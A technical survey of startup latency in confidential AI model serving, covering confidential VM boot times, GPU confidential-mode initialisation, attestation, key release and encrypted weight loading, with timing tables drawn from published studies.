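# Startup latency in confidential AI serving: attestation, key release and encrypted weight loading

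## What a confidential model server does before its first answer

A confidential model server runs an AI model in memory that the processor protects, so the company operating the machine cannot read the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or users' prompts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of this technique, called confidential computing, and NVIDIA has built support for it into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The protection slows requests somewhat, because the server encrypts what passes between the CPU and the GPU. It also increases startup latency, the time from the decision to start a server until its first answer, because the server must first prove to an outside party what hardware and software it is running, then obtain a decryption key and decrypt the weights.

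### The parties and the parts

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, distinguishes a model owner, a service provider (usually a cloud operator) and a user who supplies the data. The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from the model owner and the provider. The provider wants to host the service and assure the others that it cannot see any of this. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also describes a risk to the provider, which is that a tenant's program may contain malicious code or try to break out of its virtual machine.

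A system can protect the user's data, the model, or both. A service that runs a freely downloadable model has no weights to hide, so it can skip key release and weight decryption, though its users may still want proof of what is running. A lab that installs a proprietary model in a customer's data centre needs the whole procedure.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or silently alter. A CPU TEE, here Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, protects the entire memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM). *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the AMD version, in which a small security processor on the CPU chip generates a separate memory key for each VM. The hypervisor, the host software that runs the VMs, never has that key. But it still schedules the VM and can pause or kill it at any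 time, so the design doesn't guarantee that a CVM will start promptly or stay available.

GPU confidential mode is the NVIDIA setting that blocks the host from accessing GPU memory and encrypts traffic between the CVM and the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) scanned the 16 MB window through which a host normally reads an H100's control registers. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. The GPU cannot access the CVM's protected memory, so data travels between them through a bounce buffer, which is shared memory outside the CVM that holds only encrypted data. Newer hardware can avoid the bounce buffer with TEE-IO, which lets a device access the CVM's memory directly over an encrypted link (the device protocol is TDISP). Both the CPU and the GPU must support TEE-IO.

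In attestation, hardware signs its measurements and a verifier checks them before anyone trusts the machine. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the firmware, software or configuration that the machine loaded. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values and checks that the hardware's certificates are still valid. A key broker then releases a decryption key only if the machine's attestation satisfies a stated policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation* documents Trustee, an open-source verifier and broker whose default policy rejects any client without valid evidence.

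### One startup in order

1. Allocate a host and a GPU. The scheduler needs a machine whose GPUs are already in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which covers the software stack that NVIDIA released for production in May 2026, requires the mode on every GPU of such a host and rules out splitting one GPU between tenants. An idle ordinary machine is therefore no help, and neither is half a GPU.
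2. Boot the CVM. The host assigns the GPU to a new VM, the CPU's TEE measures the VM's initial image, and the VM boots its own firmware, kernel and drivers. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, note that the VM has to repeat most of the steps that the physical host performed when it booted. On Kubernetes, the common system for scheduling containers, NVIDIA's design wraps each group of containers in a small VM of its own, so a container start becomes a VM boot.
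3. Initialise the GPU. The GPU's internal controllers start in a chain, with a signature check on the firmware. The driver inside the CVM then agrees on a shared secret with the GPU and derives session keys from it (44 on an H100, going by Gu and colleagues' list), and a firewall shuts the host out.
4. Attest. The CVM gathers signed reports from the CPU and the GPU, and a verifier checks them. Programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running code on its GPUs, may start only after this succeeds.
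5. Fetch the key. The CVM presents the result of the attestation to the key broker, which sends back the decryption key in a form that only this CVM can open.
6. Read and decrypt the weights. Storage outside the CVM holds only encrypted weights. The CVM copies them into its protected memory and decrypts them there.
7. Copy the weights to the GPU. Without TEE-IO, the CVM encrypts the weights a second time, now with a session key, and the GPU collects them from the bounce buffer and decrypts them.
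8. Start the inference engine, the program that takes in requests and runs the model on them. It imports its libraries, opens a CUDA context (the state that a program holds on an NVIDIA GPU), compiles the model and sets aside working memory. In confidential mode each context needs secure copy channels, and the GPU has a limited number of them.
9. Serve. For end-to-end protection, the user's client can check the attestation for itself and encrypt the prompt with a public key from the signed report.

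In practice the steps overlap. The engine normally loads the weights itself, so steps 6 and 7 happen during step 8. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* that compilation needs the addresses and shapes of the weights but not their values, so the weights can be copied in the background. A confidential server could therefore compile while it waits for its key, unless the model owner also keeps the architecture secret. Only three ordering constraints are fixed: CUDA has to wait for attestation, decryption for the key, and the encrypted copy for the session keys.

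### How often each cost recurs

A step may run once in the life of a machine or on every request, and how often it runs matters as much for scaling as how long it takes. An ordinary server also runs many of these steps.

| Work | Recurs | Does an ordinary server pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the GPUs to confidential mode | Per host | No |
| Booting the VM | Per instance | Yes, if it runs in a fresh VM; without memory protection |
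| Initialising the GPU | Per instance | Driver start yes; session keys and firewall no |
| Attesting CPU and GPU | Per instance, and again after the attestation token expires | No |
| Fetching the decryption key | Per model load | Usually not |
| Reading the weights | Per model load | Yes |
| Decrypting the weights | Per model load | Usually not |
| Copying the weights to the GPU | Per model load | Yes, without the extra encryption |
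| Starting the engine's processes | Per instance | Yes |
| Compiling, profiling memory, capturing graphs | Per model load | Yes |
| Encrypting prompts and outputs on the way to and from the GPU | Per request | No |

The delay in the first row applies per host because the GPU can store the mode setting in an attached memory chip. The setting takes effect at the next reset, and an operator would normally change it long before any user is waiting.

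A running instance may have to repeat some of its startup steps if the operator is careless. An NVIDIA driver ordinarily shuts the GPU down when no program is using it. In confidential mode, this destroys the session keys, and the GPU cannot negotiate new ones until a reset wipes it (NVIDIA, 2025). Operators therefore run a background service to keep the driver loaded. Google Cloud warns customers not to restart this service, because doing so can break the secure connection and force a VM reboot. After each reboot, the operator or a script must also set the GPU to its ready state again.

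Successful attestation gives the CVM a token, which it uses to request keys until the token expires. A server that loads one model and keeps it may never need a second token, but one that fetches a new key every few hours probably will. How often that server attests then depends on the token lifetime the operator chooses.

Individual requests do not incur this delay. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time startup event that adds no latency to inference. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a consistent result: an attestation layer on top of a TDX CVM with a confidential GPU added no overhead compared with a plain CVM when serving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The developers were testing their own system, but the result is to be expected from software that helps with attestation and is not involved in inference afterward.

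### The ordinary cold start

A cold start means serving a request when no ready instance exists, so that the user waits out the startup too. Kim and colleagues timed cold starts without any confidential computing, and their figures give a baseline for the steps that every server pays. They ran vLLM version 0.20, a widely used open-source inference engine, under ServerlessLLM, a system that starts engines on demand. Each of their two servers was a virtual machine with an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU (48 GB), eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory and a disk that reads 4.9 GB per second. Across six models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, a cold start took between 57 and 85 seconds. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights fill 15.2 GB, it took 74.3 seconds:

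| Stage | What the engine does | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process start | Creates the front-end process and imports large Python libraries | 7.5 | 10% |
| Engine initialisation | Starts a second process, imports the libraries again, initialises CUDA, inspects the model | 17.2 | 23% |
| Loading | Builds the layers, reads the weights from disk, copies them to the GPU | 6.9 | 9% |
| Compilation | Turns the model's Python code into GPU programs | 24.4 | 33% |
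| Cache profiling | Runs the model on dummy input to see how much memory is left for the KV cache, which holds the state of requests in progress | 12.6 | 17% |
| Graph capture, first token | Records GPU command sequences for quick replay, then answers | 5.7 | 8% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other stages from the total.

Loading takes less than a tenth of this cold start, and it is the only stage here in which a confidential server decrypts weights and sends them through the bounce buffer. If encryption doubled the loading time, the cold start would grow by about 9%. That percentage does not carry over to large models, which take longer to load. At the loading rate here of about 2.2 GB per second, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take roughly a minute just to load.

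The 74.3-second baseline also excludes VM boot and the container image download, because the servers were already running with the software installed. NVIDIA's list of GPUs for its confidential stack does not include the A6000, so nobody can repeat the experiment on the same card with confidential mode on. The part of the setup that does not depend on the model varies by engine, taking about 15 seconds in vLLM, 22.3 seconds in SGLang and 32.5 seconds in TensorRT-LLM.

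Most of the ordinary cold start is also avoidable. Kim and colleagues built CAIRN, a system that keeps weights and compiled code in a memory pool shared between servers and prepares engine processes before a model is requested. It cut the six cold starts to between 11 and 21 seconds, with Qwen2.5-7B at 16.0. The confidential steps add proportionally much more to these shorter starts. If they took ten seconds, they would lengthen a 74.3-second start by 13% and a 16.0-second start by 63%.

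A confidential server probably could not achieve all of these savings. CAIRN registers its shared pool with the GPU using cudaHostRegister, a CUDA function that NVIDIA lists as unsupported in confidential mode. The pool would also lie outside the CVM, so the server would have to check any compiled code from the pool before running it alongside decrypted weights.

### When startup time matters

A server that takes 74.3 seconds to start and then runs for four weeks spends about 0.003% of its time starting. Neither its owner nor its users would notice if startup took twice as long. For a service with steady traffic, startup latency is almost irrelevant except during recovery from a failure.

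Serverless platforms, by contrast, start instances when requests arrive and stop them when requests stop, even if that leaves none running (scaling to zero). If *S* is the startup time and *p* the share of requests that find no ready instance, startup adds *p* × *S* to the average wait. With *S* at 74.3 seconds, the average rises by 0.07 seconds if one request in a thousand finds no ready instance, and by 37 seconds if half of requests do. Even in the first case, the one user in a thousand who needs a new instance still waits the full 74.3 seconds.

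Startup also reduces capacity, because a GPU can't serve requests while it is starting. If a GPU starts afresh for every request, takes 74 seconds to start and then works for ten seconds, it can handle about 43 requests an hour. Another 30 seconds of confidential steps would cut that to about 32. Requests queue for longer as capacity falls. Kim and colleagues simulated 16 servers with four GPUs each, releasing each GPU as soon as its request finished. At 3.2 requests per second, 15.6% of requests had no first token after 300 seconds. With CAIRN's shorter cold starts, the figure was 2.1%.

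The usual remedy is a warm instance, which the operator keeps ready with some or all of the startup steps already done. For ordinary cloud functions, this cuts the wait to a second or less at little expense. For language models, it ties up GPUs that the platform meant to share, and confidential mode makes that cost harder to reduce because a tenant gets a whole GPU or none. Much therefore depends on how far an operator can prepare an instance before knowing which model it will serve. The operator may be able to complete the per-instance steps by then, but few of the per-model steps.

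### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have timed single stages, such as booting a CVM or copying weights to a GPU. These experiments are the best guide to why a stage is slow and how to speed it up. But they were run on different machines, and a stage that takes a long time on its own may overlap with another in a real startup.

Whole-system prototypes capture the overlaps, but their results apply only to one design and one set of hardware. Whether a result bears on startup also depends on the workload tested. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measures how much throughput a confidential server loses when it serves a single model steadily. It deliberately leaves out model switching, so its results don't bear on startup. It cites more relevant earlier work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues, who switched models under load and found that switching took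 longer in confidential mode.

Documents from deployed services can show which steps an operator actually performs and which of those it does ahead of time. These documents usually come from companies with a product to sell, and they seldom include timings.

Nobody has timed some of these stages together, so their combined time has to be estimated by adding them up. A plain sum overstates the total where steps can run in parallel, but assuming perfect overlap is too optimistic. When Kim and colleagues prepared a spare engine process in the background, it competed for the processor with the cold starts under way and lengthened them from 15.9 to 18.1 seconds and from 14.5 to 18.6 seconds. Encrypting weights on the CPU while a confidential server's engine starts is likely to cause some of the same interference.

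## Controlled experiments on booting confidential VMs and GPUs

The ordinary cold start of 74.3 seconds does not include the time to boot the machine. A confidential server usually starts in a fresh CVM, so the time to boot that CVM must be added. Several research groups have timed CVM boots on machines without GPUs, mostly because they want to run cloud functions that finish in about a second, and a ten-second boot is too slow for those. Much less data is available for GPU servers, and one important step has no published timing.

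### Why a confidential VM boots more slowly

When a host starts an ordinary VM, it copies in some firmware or a kernel, lets the VM run, and supplies the rest of the memory as the VM touches it. A CVM needs extra work at several points:

1. The hardware creates a memory key for the new VM.
2. The hardware hashes and encrypts the first code and data that the VM will run. The hashes form the launch measurement, which a verifier checks later.
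3. The host withdraws the VM's memory from its own use.
4. The VM accepts each page of memory before using it (AMD's term is validation), so that the host cannot swap one page for another unnoticed.
5. Whenever the VM needs the host's help, control passes through additional checks, so each of these exits takes longer.

On AMD's SEV-SNP, the host sends launch commands to the security processor, which is slower than the main cores. Intel's TDX has no such processor and relies on the TDX module, trusted software that runs in a special mode on the server's main cores. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) found that instructions causing an exit took 240% longer on average in an SEV-SNP guest than in an ordinary one, and 472% longer in a TDX guest, probably because each exit goes through the TDX module.

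*SEVeriFast* (Holmes, Waterman and Williams, 2024) reports that hashing and encrypting the initial memory on AMD machines takes roughly a quarter of a second per megabyte. A 1 MB firmware image took 257 milliseconds, a 3.3 MB compressed kernel took 840 milliseconds, and the same kernel uncompressed, at 23 MB, took 5.65 seconds. At that rate, the 15.2 GB of weights in the earlier example would take about an hour, so they have to be left out of the initial image and loaded after boot.

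### Boot time and memory size

Misono and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of the two technologies. Their AMD machine had a 96-core EPYC 9654P, and their Intel machine had two 56-core Xeon Platinum 8570s. On each, they booted Linux in an ordinary VM and in a CVM, both with eight virtual processors, and varied the memory from 8 to 256 GB. They loaded the kernel directly, used an unencrypted disk, and timed each boot until the guest had started its system services. The table gives the median of ten runs, in seconds.

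| Guest memory | Ordinary VM (AMD) | SEV-SNP | Ordinary VM (Intel) | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 4.27 | 10.33 | 2.80 | 10.66 |
| 64 GB | 4.53 | 14.98 | 3.21 | 15.86 |
| 128 GB | 4.76 | 20.25 | 3.59 | 18.75 |
| 256 GB | 5.17 | 30.75 | 4.32 | 24.04 |

*Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Niroula, Shan and Ding, 2026) cites these results as increases of up to 231% for SEV-SNP and up to 394% for TDX, and leaves VM startup out of its own experiments because others had already measured it. The cited figures are somewhat misleading because they apply to a guest with 64 GB of memory. At 256 GB, the increases are 495% and 456%.

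The extra time falls in different places on the two platforms. With 64 GB of memory, the stages took this many seconds:

| Stage | Ordinary VM (AMD) | SEV-SNP | Ordinary VM (Intel) | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host prepares the VM | 0.07 | 6.19 | 0.06 | 1.86 |
| Firmware | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Linux kernel | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 7.59 |
| System services | 2.30 | 6.06 | 1.13 | 5.35 |

On SEV-SNP, most of the increase comes before the guest runs its first instruction, while on TDX half of it comes during kernel startup. Host preparation also grows more with memory than any other stage, from 1.9 seconds at 8 GB to 21.4 seconds at 256 GB on SEV-SNP, and from 0.3 to 7.3 seconds on TDX.

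Misono and colleagues attribute this growth to KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Before launch, KVM separates the guest's entire memory from normal host memory. Encryption and measurement don't explain the growth, because the guest accepts most of its pages later. A test with an older software stack on the same AMD machine supports their explanation. A 256 GB SEV-SNP guest booted in 10.0 seconds with host kernel 6.8, compared with 30.75 seconds with kernel 6.9. Much of the extra boot time for large guests depends on how the host software manages memory, and a newer kernel could reduce or increase it.

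These experiments were careful, but they used 2024 software. The hosts ran patched versions of Linux from AMD and Intel because mainstream Linux did not yet fully support either company's confidential VM technology. Intel also provided the TDX machine and approved the results before publication.

*Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono et al., 2025), which presents the serverless system Hacher, reports a smaller gap, with about 8.3 seconds for an SEV-SNP guest and 3.7 for an ordinary VM. The tests used an older AMD processor, the EPYC 7713P, with host kernel 6.8. These times are close to the earlier ones on that kernel, which were 8.8 to 10.0 seconds for CVMs and 4.3 to 5.2 for ordinary VMs. The two papers share some researchers and used similar software, so the agreement is reassuring but not an independent replication.

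### Accepting memory after boot

Some of the memory delay occurs only after boot. Misono and colleagues ran a program that allocated 32 GB in one call inside a 64 GB guest. The first attempt took 28.1 seconds on SEV-SNP and 29.1 on TDX, compared with 17.6 and 15.2 seconds in the ordinary VMs. On the second attempt, when the guest had already accepted the pages, the difference was less than 5%. First use therefore added about 0.3 seconds per gigabyte on SEV-SNP and 0.4 on TDX.

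A model server incurs this delay when it reads weights into memory it has not touched before. At those rates, 15.2 GB of weights would add 5 to 7 seconds to loading. This estimate is probably too high for a real server, because even the ordinary VMs in this test needed half a second per gigabyte, which is slower than the complete loading stage in Kim and colleagues' cold start. A loader that uses several threads or reuses a small buffer should be faster.

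Page size can greatly affect how long memory validation takes. Sabanic and colleagues built a security monitor that validates memory in 4 KB pages, taking 24 microseconds for each because every validation requires an exit to the host. When they made the monitor prepare 16 GB in advance, boot took 238 seconds longer, though validation at that rate accounts for only about 100 of those seconds. By contrast, Holmes and colleagues validated a 256 MB guest in just over 60 milliseconds with small pages and in less than one millisecond with large ones. If a CVM takes minutes to boot, its operator should probably check the page size first.

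### From test guests to model servers

Most of the guests in these experiments are far smaller than a model server. Holmes and colleagues gave theirs one virtual processor and 256 MB of memory, while the confidential cloud machine in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* has 26 virtual processors and 234 GB of memory for a single H100. Interpolating between the 128 GB and 256 GB rows of the table above suggests that a TDX guest with 234 GB would boot in about 23 seconds, some 19 seconds longer than an ordinary VM. The extra time would lengthen the 74.3-second cold start by about a quarter.

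If boot time kept rising linearly with memory, a 1 TB guest would need about 94 seconds to boot on SEV-SNP and 56 on TDX. These figures are extrapolated well beyond the tested range, so they are only a reason to time such a guest before planning around it. Cutting a guest's memory from 256 to 64 GB would save roughly 16 seconds on SEV-SNP and 8 on TDX, provided the server can decrypt the weights in pieces instead of holding them all in memory at once.

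The ordinary VM in this comparison may also have booted faster than an ordinary VM with a GPU would. It had no GPU, so its host could allocate memory gradually. When a host assigns a GPU to an ordinary VM, it normally has to reserve all of the guest's memory before boot so that the GPU can reach it. That would lengthen the ordinary boot and narrow the gap. A paired test of GPU guests with the protection on and off would settle the matter, but the published GPU benchmarks do not cover startup. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the two modes closely on a server with eight B200s, rebooting for clean measurements, but they state that they did not measure CVM startup.

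### How SEVeriFast shortens the boot

A microVM is a virtual machine with very little virtual hardware, which cloud providers use to run short functions. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running microVMs, starts one in about 40 milliseconds by skipping the firmware and loading an uncompressed kernel directly. That approach fails under SEV-SNP, because the security processor would have to hash the complete kernel. Holmes and colleagues designed SEVeriFast to give the security processor as little as possible to hash. It works as follows:

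1. Before any VM starts, the operator compresses the kernel and computes hashes of the kernel and of the initial RAM disk, a small file system that Linux uses during boot. Doing this in advance removes up to 23 milliseconds from each launch.
2. At launch, the host loads a boot verifier of about 13 KB, the two hashes and a few small data structures. The security processor hashes and encrypts only these, which takes about 8 milliseconds.
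3. The host places the compressed kernel and the RAM disk in unprotected memory.
4. The VM starts running the verifier, which sets up encrypted memory and validates its pages.
5. The verifier copies the kernel and the RAM disk into encrypted memory and hashes them there on the main processor, which is much faster than the security processor.
6. If the hashes match, the kernel decompresses itself and boots.

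If a dishonest host supplies a different kernel, the verifier will reject it. If the host also replaces the verifier or the hashes, the launch measurement changes and the owner's attestation check fails.

Adding a boot component and compressing the kernel both go against normal microVM practice, but they are worthwhile here because the verifier must copy and hash every byte of the kernel. Compression shrinks Amazon's microVM kernel from 43 to 7.1 MB, which saves more time on copying and hashing than decompression adds. To keep the rest of the initial image small, the designers included either each data structure that Linux needs or the code to generate it, whichever was smaller.

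The 86-93% improvement was measured against the standard combination of QEMU, a widely used program for running VMs, and OVMF, an open-source firmware package. On an EPYC 7313P, averaged over 100 boots, SEVeriFast cut boot time by 86.1% with an Ubuntu kernel, 88.5% with Amazon's and 93.8% with a minimal one. Boot times for the first two kernels include about 200 milliseconds of attestation, which the minimal kernel skipped because it had no network. With Amazon's kernel, the time to hash initial memory fell from 288 to 8 milliseconds, and the time spent in the firmware or verifier fell from 3,181 to 25 milliseconds.

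SEVeriFast was still about four times slower than Firecracker without SEV. Linux itself took 2.3 times as long to boot, which the designers attribute to slower exits and memory checks. For a model server, the absolute time saved, about 3.4 seconds, matters more than the ratio. A GPU guest would also need a larger kernel with more drivers, and SEVeriFast does not reduce the time a host spends preparing hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

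### Is the firmware to blame?

Most of SEVeriFast's advantage comes from the three seconds that OVMF took in the baseline. Firmware took longer in other tests. In *Serverless Functions Made Confidential and Efficient with Split Containers*, Shi, Gu and colleagues (2025) timed a default CVM from Kata, software that runs each container in its own VM, at 6.3 seconds, including 4.9 seconds for the firmware. In *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024), the firmware of a regular SEV guest took 5.3 seconds.

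At the 2024 KVM Forum, a Linux virtualisation conference, Feldman-Fitzthum of IBM Research disputed the conclusion that many readers drew from such figures, in *Is OVMF too slow for Serverless Confidential Computing?* Feldman-Fitzthum traced slow boots in Kata to a chain of unlucky settings. When the VM had a virtual random-number device, OVMF also set up a virtual disk controller, and in doing so wrote boot settings to emulated flash memory. The writes, rather than the device itself, caused the delay, and they were no longer slow with a newer host kernel. Page validation added some overhead, though less than expected. Feldman-Fitzthum concluded that OVMF is "not inherently slow with Confidential Computing" but is complex and hard to optimise.

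Misono and colleagues timed the OVMF firmware on an AMD machine. In a confidential VM, it took 3.8 seconds with the older software stack and 1.13 seconds with the newer one, compared with 0.9 seconds in an ordinary VM. On TDX, the equivalent firmware added only 0.3 seconds.

Holmes and colleagues were right that OVMF does a lot of work that a microVM doesn't need, and a 13 KB verifier will always be faster. But the 88.5% improvement they report with Amazon's kernel depends on a slow baseline. If OVMF had taken 1.13 seconds on their machine too, the improvement would be about 75%, by a rough calculation. Anyone running model servers can probably get most of the benefit by updating the host software and removing devices that the guest doesn't need.

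Boot time also depends on what the owner requires of the firmware. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* modified both OVMF and the kernel, and averaged five boots of each version. The regular guest took 21.1 seconds in total, including 13.4 in user space after the kernel had started. The modified version took 29.4 seconds, and 46.0 when it booted from an encrypted image. A model owner who wants to hide the operating system image as well as the weights may therefore wait considerably longer at boot.

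### Many launches at once

A single security processor serves every SEV-SNP guest on the chip, so launches queue. Holmes and colleagues started up to 50 SEVeriFast guests together and found that the average boot time rose linearly to about 1.8 seconds. Without SEV, it stayed almost constant. They suspected that the security processor caused the slowdown, since QEMU with OVMF showed the same pattern.

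Shi and colleagues booted one optimised SEV microVM in 334 milliseconds on their machine, but 200 started together took 28.5 seconds, or about 0.14 seconds per guest. Adding processor cores made no difference. They report that TDX does not have this problem, though a single TDX launch took 1.8 seconds. TDX times were much longer in Misono and colleagues' experiment because its fuller guests also had to start their system services.

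*Reducio* (Ramaswamy, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) lists 334 milliseconds for the optimised microVM, as Shi and colleagues do, but 6,803 for the default Kata CVM, where the earlier paper has 6,308. Two digits were probably transposed. *Reducio*'s table also gives 2,977 milliseconds for Gramine-TDX, which runs applications on a small library operating system.

The queue is a serious obstacle for cloud functions, where one machine may receive 200 launch requests at once, but it should hardly affect GPU servers. Since tenants cannot share a GPU, a host with eight GPUs can run at most eight confidential GPU guests. At 0.14 seconds each, the last of eight simultaneous launches would wait about a second. At the 0.288 seconds that the standard firmware needed for hashing and encryption, all eight would take 2.3 seconds. The queue could still matter if an operator packed many small CVMs without GPUs onto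 the same host.

### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

Once the CVM is running, its driver has to bring up the GPU. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence on an H100 by intercepting the driver's calls and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents and public documents:

1. The GPU resets, which puts confidential mode into effect and clears whatever the previous tenant left behind.
2. The first controller to start, the Foundation Security Processor, checks its own firmware against code fixed in the chip. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks the same firmware as well.
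3. The driver unpacks two firmware images that come with it and places them in unprotected memory. It sends the Foundation Security Processor the address of the first image, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
4. The Foundation Security Processor verifies the first image and starts it. That image then copies the second one into GPU memory, verifies it and starts the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU from then on.
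5. The driver and the GPU System Processor set up an encrypted session using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys.
6. The firewall shuts out the host.

An operator can reset the GPU in advance, while it is idle, but the SPDM exchange involves the driver inside the CVM, so it has to wait until the CVM has booted. The sequence may differ slightly on Blackwell GPUs, where the driver code suggests that another controller, SEC2, can start the GPU System Processor.

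Nobody has published timings for GPU reset or driver initialisation in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues describe the steps but do not time them. Compared with an ordinary driver start, confidential mode mainly adds the key exchange, the firewall and the encryption of commands between driver and GPU. One key exchange should be quick, but the driver and the GPU System Processor exchange a lot of data. Gu and colleagues counted 4,394 memory transfers between them over the life of one CVM, and each must pass through encryption and a staging buffer. Without a timed run, it's hard to say whether the total is a fraction of a second or several seconds.

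*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives the closest published figure: creating eight CUDA contexts in confidential mode took 5.2 seconds, or about 0.65 seconds each. Programs create these contexts after the driver is ready, so this figure cannot stand in for the missing number. Obtaining that number would require timing the same GPU from reset until the driver is ready, with confidential mode on and off.

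### Activating an NVSwitch partition

Servers with several GPUs add a step to startup. In NVIDIA's HGX B300, eight GPUs communicate through NVSwitch chips, and the host divides the GPUs into partitions so that each tenant can reach only its own. Yin and Wang found that activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds per tenant. The host software, Fabric Manager, must finish this before the tenant's CVM boots, so the delay adds to startup time.

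The range comes from a short period of access to one server. Yin and Wang describe their headline numbers as single benchmark runs, which can show large effects but not small differences. They also did not time partition activation with confidential mode off, so tenants who don't use that mode may also face some or all of the 10 to 20 second delay. The figure is still the only published one for this step, and it is close to the extra boot time estimated above for a 234 GB TDX guest.

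An operator can avoid the wait by activating partitions in advance, but must then choose their sizes before requests arrive. The server allowed only one partition of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two or eight of one. If two-GPU partitions are active and a customer needs four GPUs, the operator must deactivate two partitions and activate a larger one. Running these commands one after another takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the CVM can't begin to boot until they finish. Yin and Wang also found that stale partition data caused errors inside the guest, and they recommend checking the state of the fabric before each launch.

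A model that fits on one GPU may not need this step. For their single-GPU tests on the B300, Yin and Wang disabled NVLink, the connection between GPUs, in the guest's driver and bypassed the fabric check. This is impractical for larger models because the GPUs would have to communicate through the CVM's network software, which transferred about 10 MB per second, compared with 510 GB per second over NVLink.

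## Timed runs of attestation and key release

After the CVM has booted and its driver has started the GPU, the server still has to pass attestation and obtain its decryption key. Published attestation times range from under 10 milliseconds to over three seconds, mostly because the experiments measured different steps. Some timed only the CPU's part, while others timed a full exchange with both Intel's and NVIDIA's cloud services.

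### The exchange step by step

The sequence below covers both the CPU's and the GPU's evidence, and combines the descriptions by Gu and colleagues and *EnclaveX*.

| Step | What happens | Needs the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier sends a random number that the evidence must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new | If the verifier is remote |
| CPU evidence | The CPU's TEE signs the CVM's measurements | No |
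| GPU evidence | The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records | No |
| Certificate chain | The verifier receives the evidence and follows five certificates from the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate | If the verifier is remote |
| Revocation check | The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has withdrawn any of the certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) | Yes, unless cached |
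| Reference measurements | The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected hashes, called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs) | Yes, unless cached |
| Policy decision | The verifier compares the hashes and applies the owner's rules | No |
| Token | The verifier signs the result and returns it with an expiry time | If the verifier is remote |
| Ready state | Software in the CVM sets the GPU to accept programs | No |

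On TDX, the CVM gets a report of its measurements from the TDX module. It passes the report to the quoting enclave, a protected program that runs on the host outside the CVM. The enclave signs the report and returns a "quote". The verifier needs certificates from Intel to check the signature, and the host can store these in advance. An SEV-SNP guest gets its signed report from AMD's security processor instead.

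The GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's report to find the right reference lists. It also sends several OCSP requests to check for revoked certificates, which is one reason GPU attestation depends more on the network than CPU attestation does. Skipping those requests would be risky, because the GPU's certificates in a sample token published by Intel (2026) expire on 31 December 9999, so revocation is in effect the only way to retire them.

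When attestation uses both companies' cloud services, one calls the other. The CVM sends all its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, which checks the quote and forwards the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, NRAS then fetches the reference lists, makes the OCSP checks, compares the measurements and signs its own token. Intel's service verifies that token and embeds it in the one it returns to the CVM. A single request can cover up to eight GPUs, so a large server doesn't have to repeat the process for each GPU.

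A signed token can be valid even when the machine has known security problems. Intel's sample token is valid, but it describes a CPU with out-of-date security components and six advisories against it. Whoever relies on the token must decide whether that is acceptable. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source confidential inference system, accepts processors in this state, but the owner of a valuable model might not. When a server has several GPUs, a single failure makes the overall result negative. In another of Intel's samples, one GPU passes and the other has driver and firmware versions that don't match the reference lists. If the owner's policy requires a positive overall result, one such GPU would keep an eight-GPU server from getting its key.

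*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) tested a policy of this kind in practice, using CPU evidence. The system admitted the approved images and rejected three changed boot-loader events before it released a key. This supports the security of the method, but the test timed only text generation, not attestation or key release.

NVIDIA leaves the last step to a separate command that doesn't take the attestation token as input, so a badly written startup script could run the command without attesting. The weights therefore depend on the key broker for protection.

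### Why the timings differ so much

Misono and colleagues timed only the CPU's part of attestation, with no GPU, remote verifier or key broker. Getting a TDX quote took 2.75 milliseconds, and checking the certificates and the quote took another 0.91. On SEV-SNP, getting the report took 6.19 milliseconds and the checks took 3.72. Each figure is an average of ten runs. The researchers note that booting and network communication take longer than these operations.

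The software around the hardware also adds some time. In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a CVM that several containers share, each with its own proof of identity. Producing a TDX quote took about 24 milliseconds from the container's request, averaged over 20 runs. The hardware took about 7 of these, and a program that identifies the calling container and puts a hash of its identity into the quote took the other 17. The timing excludes external verification. The paper's description of the hardware is also flawed, because it names Intel's Ice Lake processors, which came out before TDX existed.

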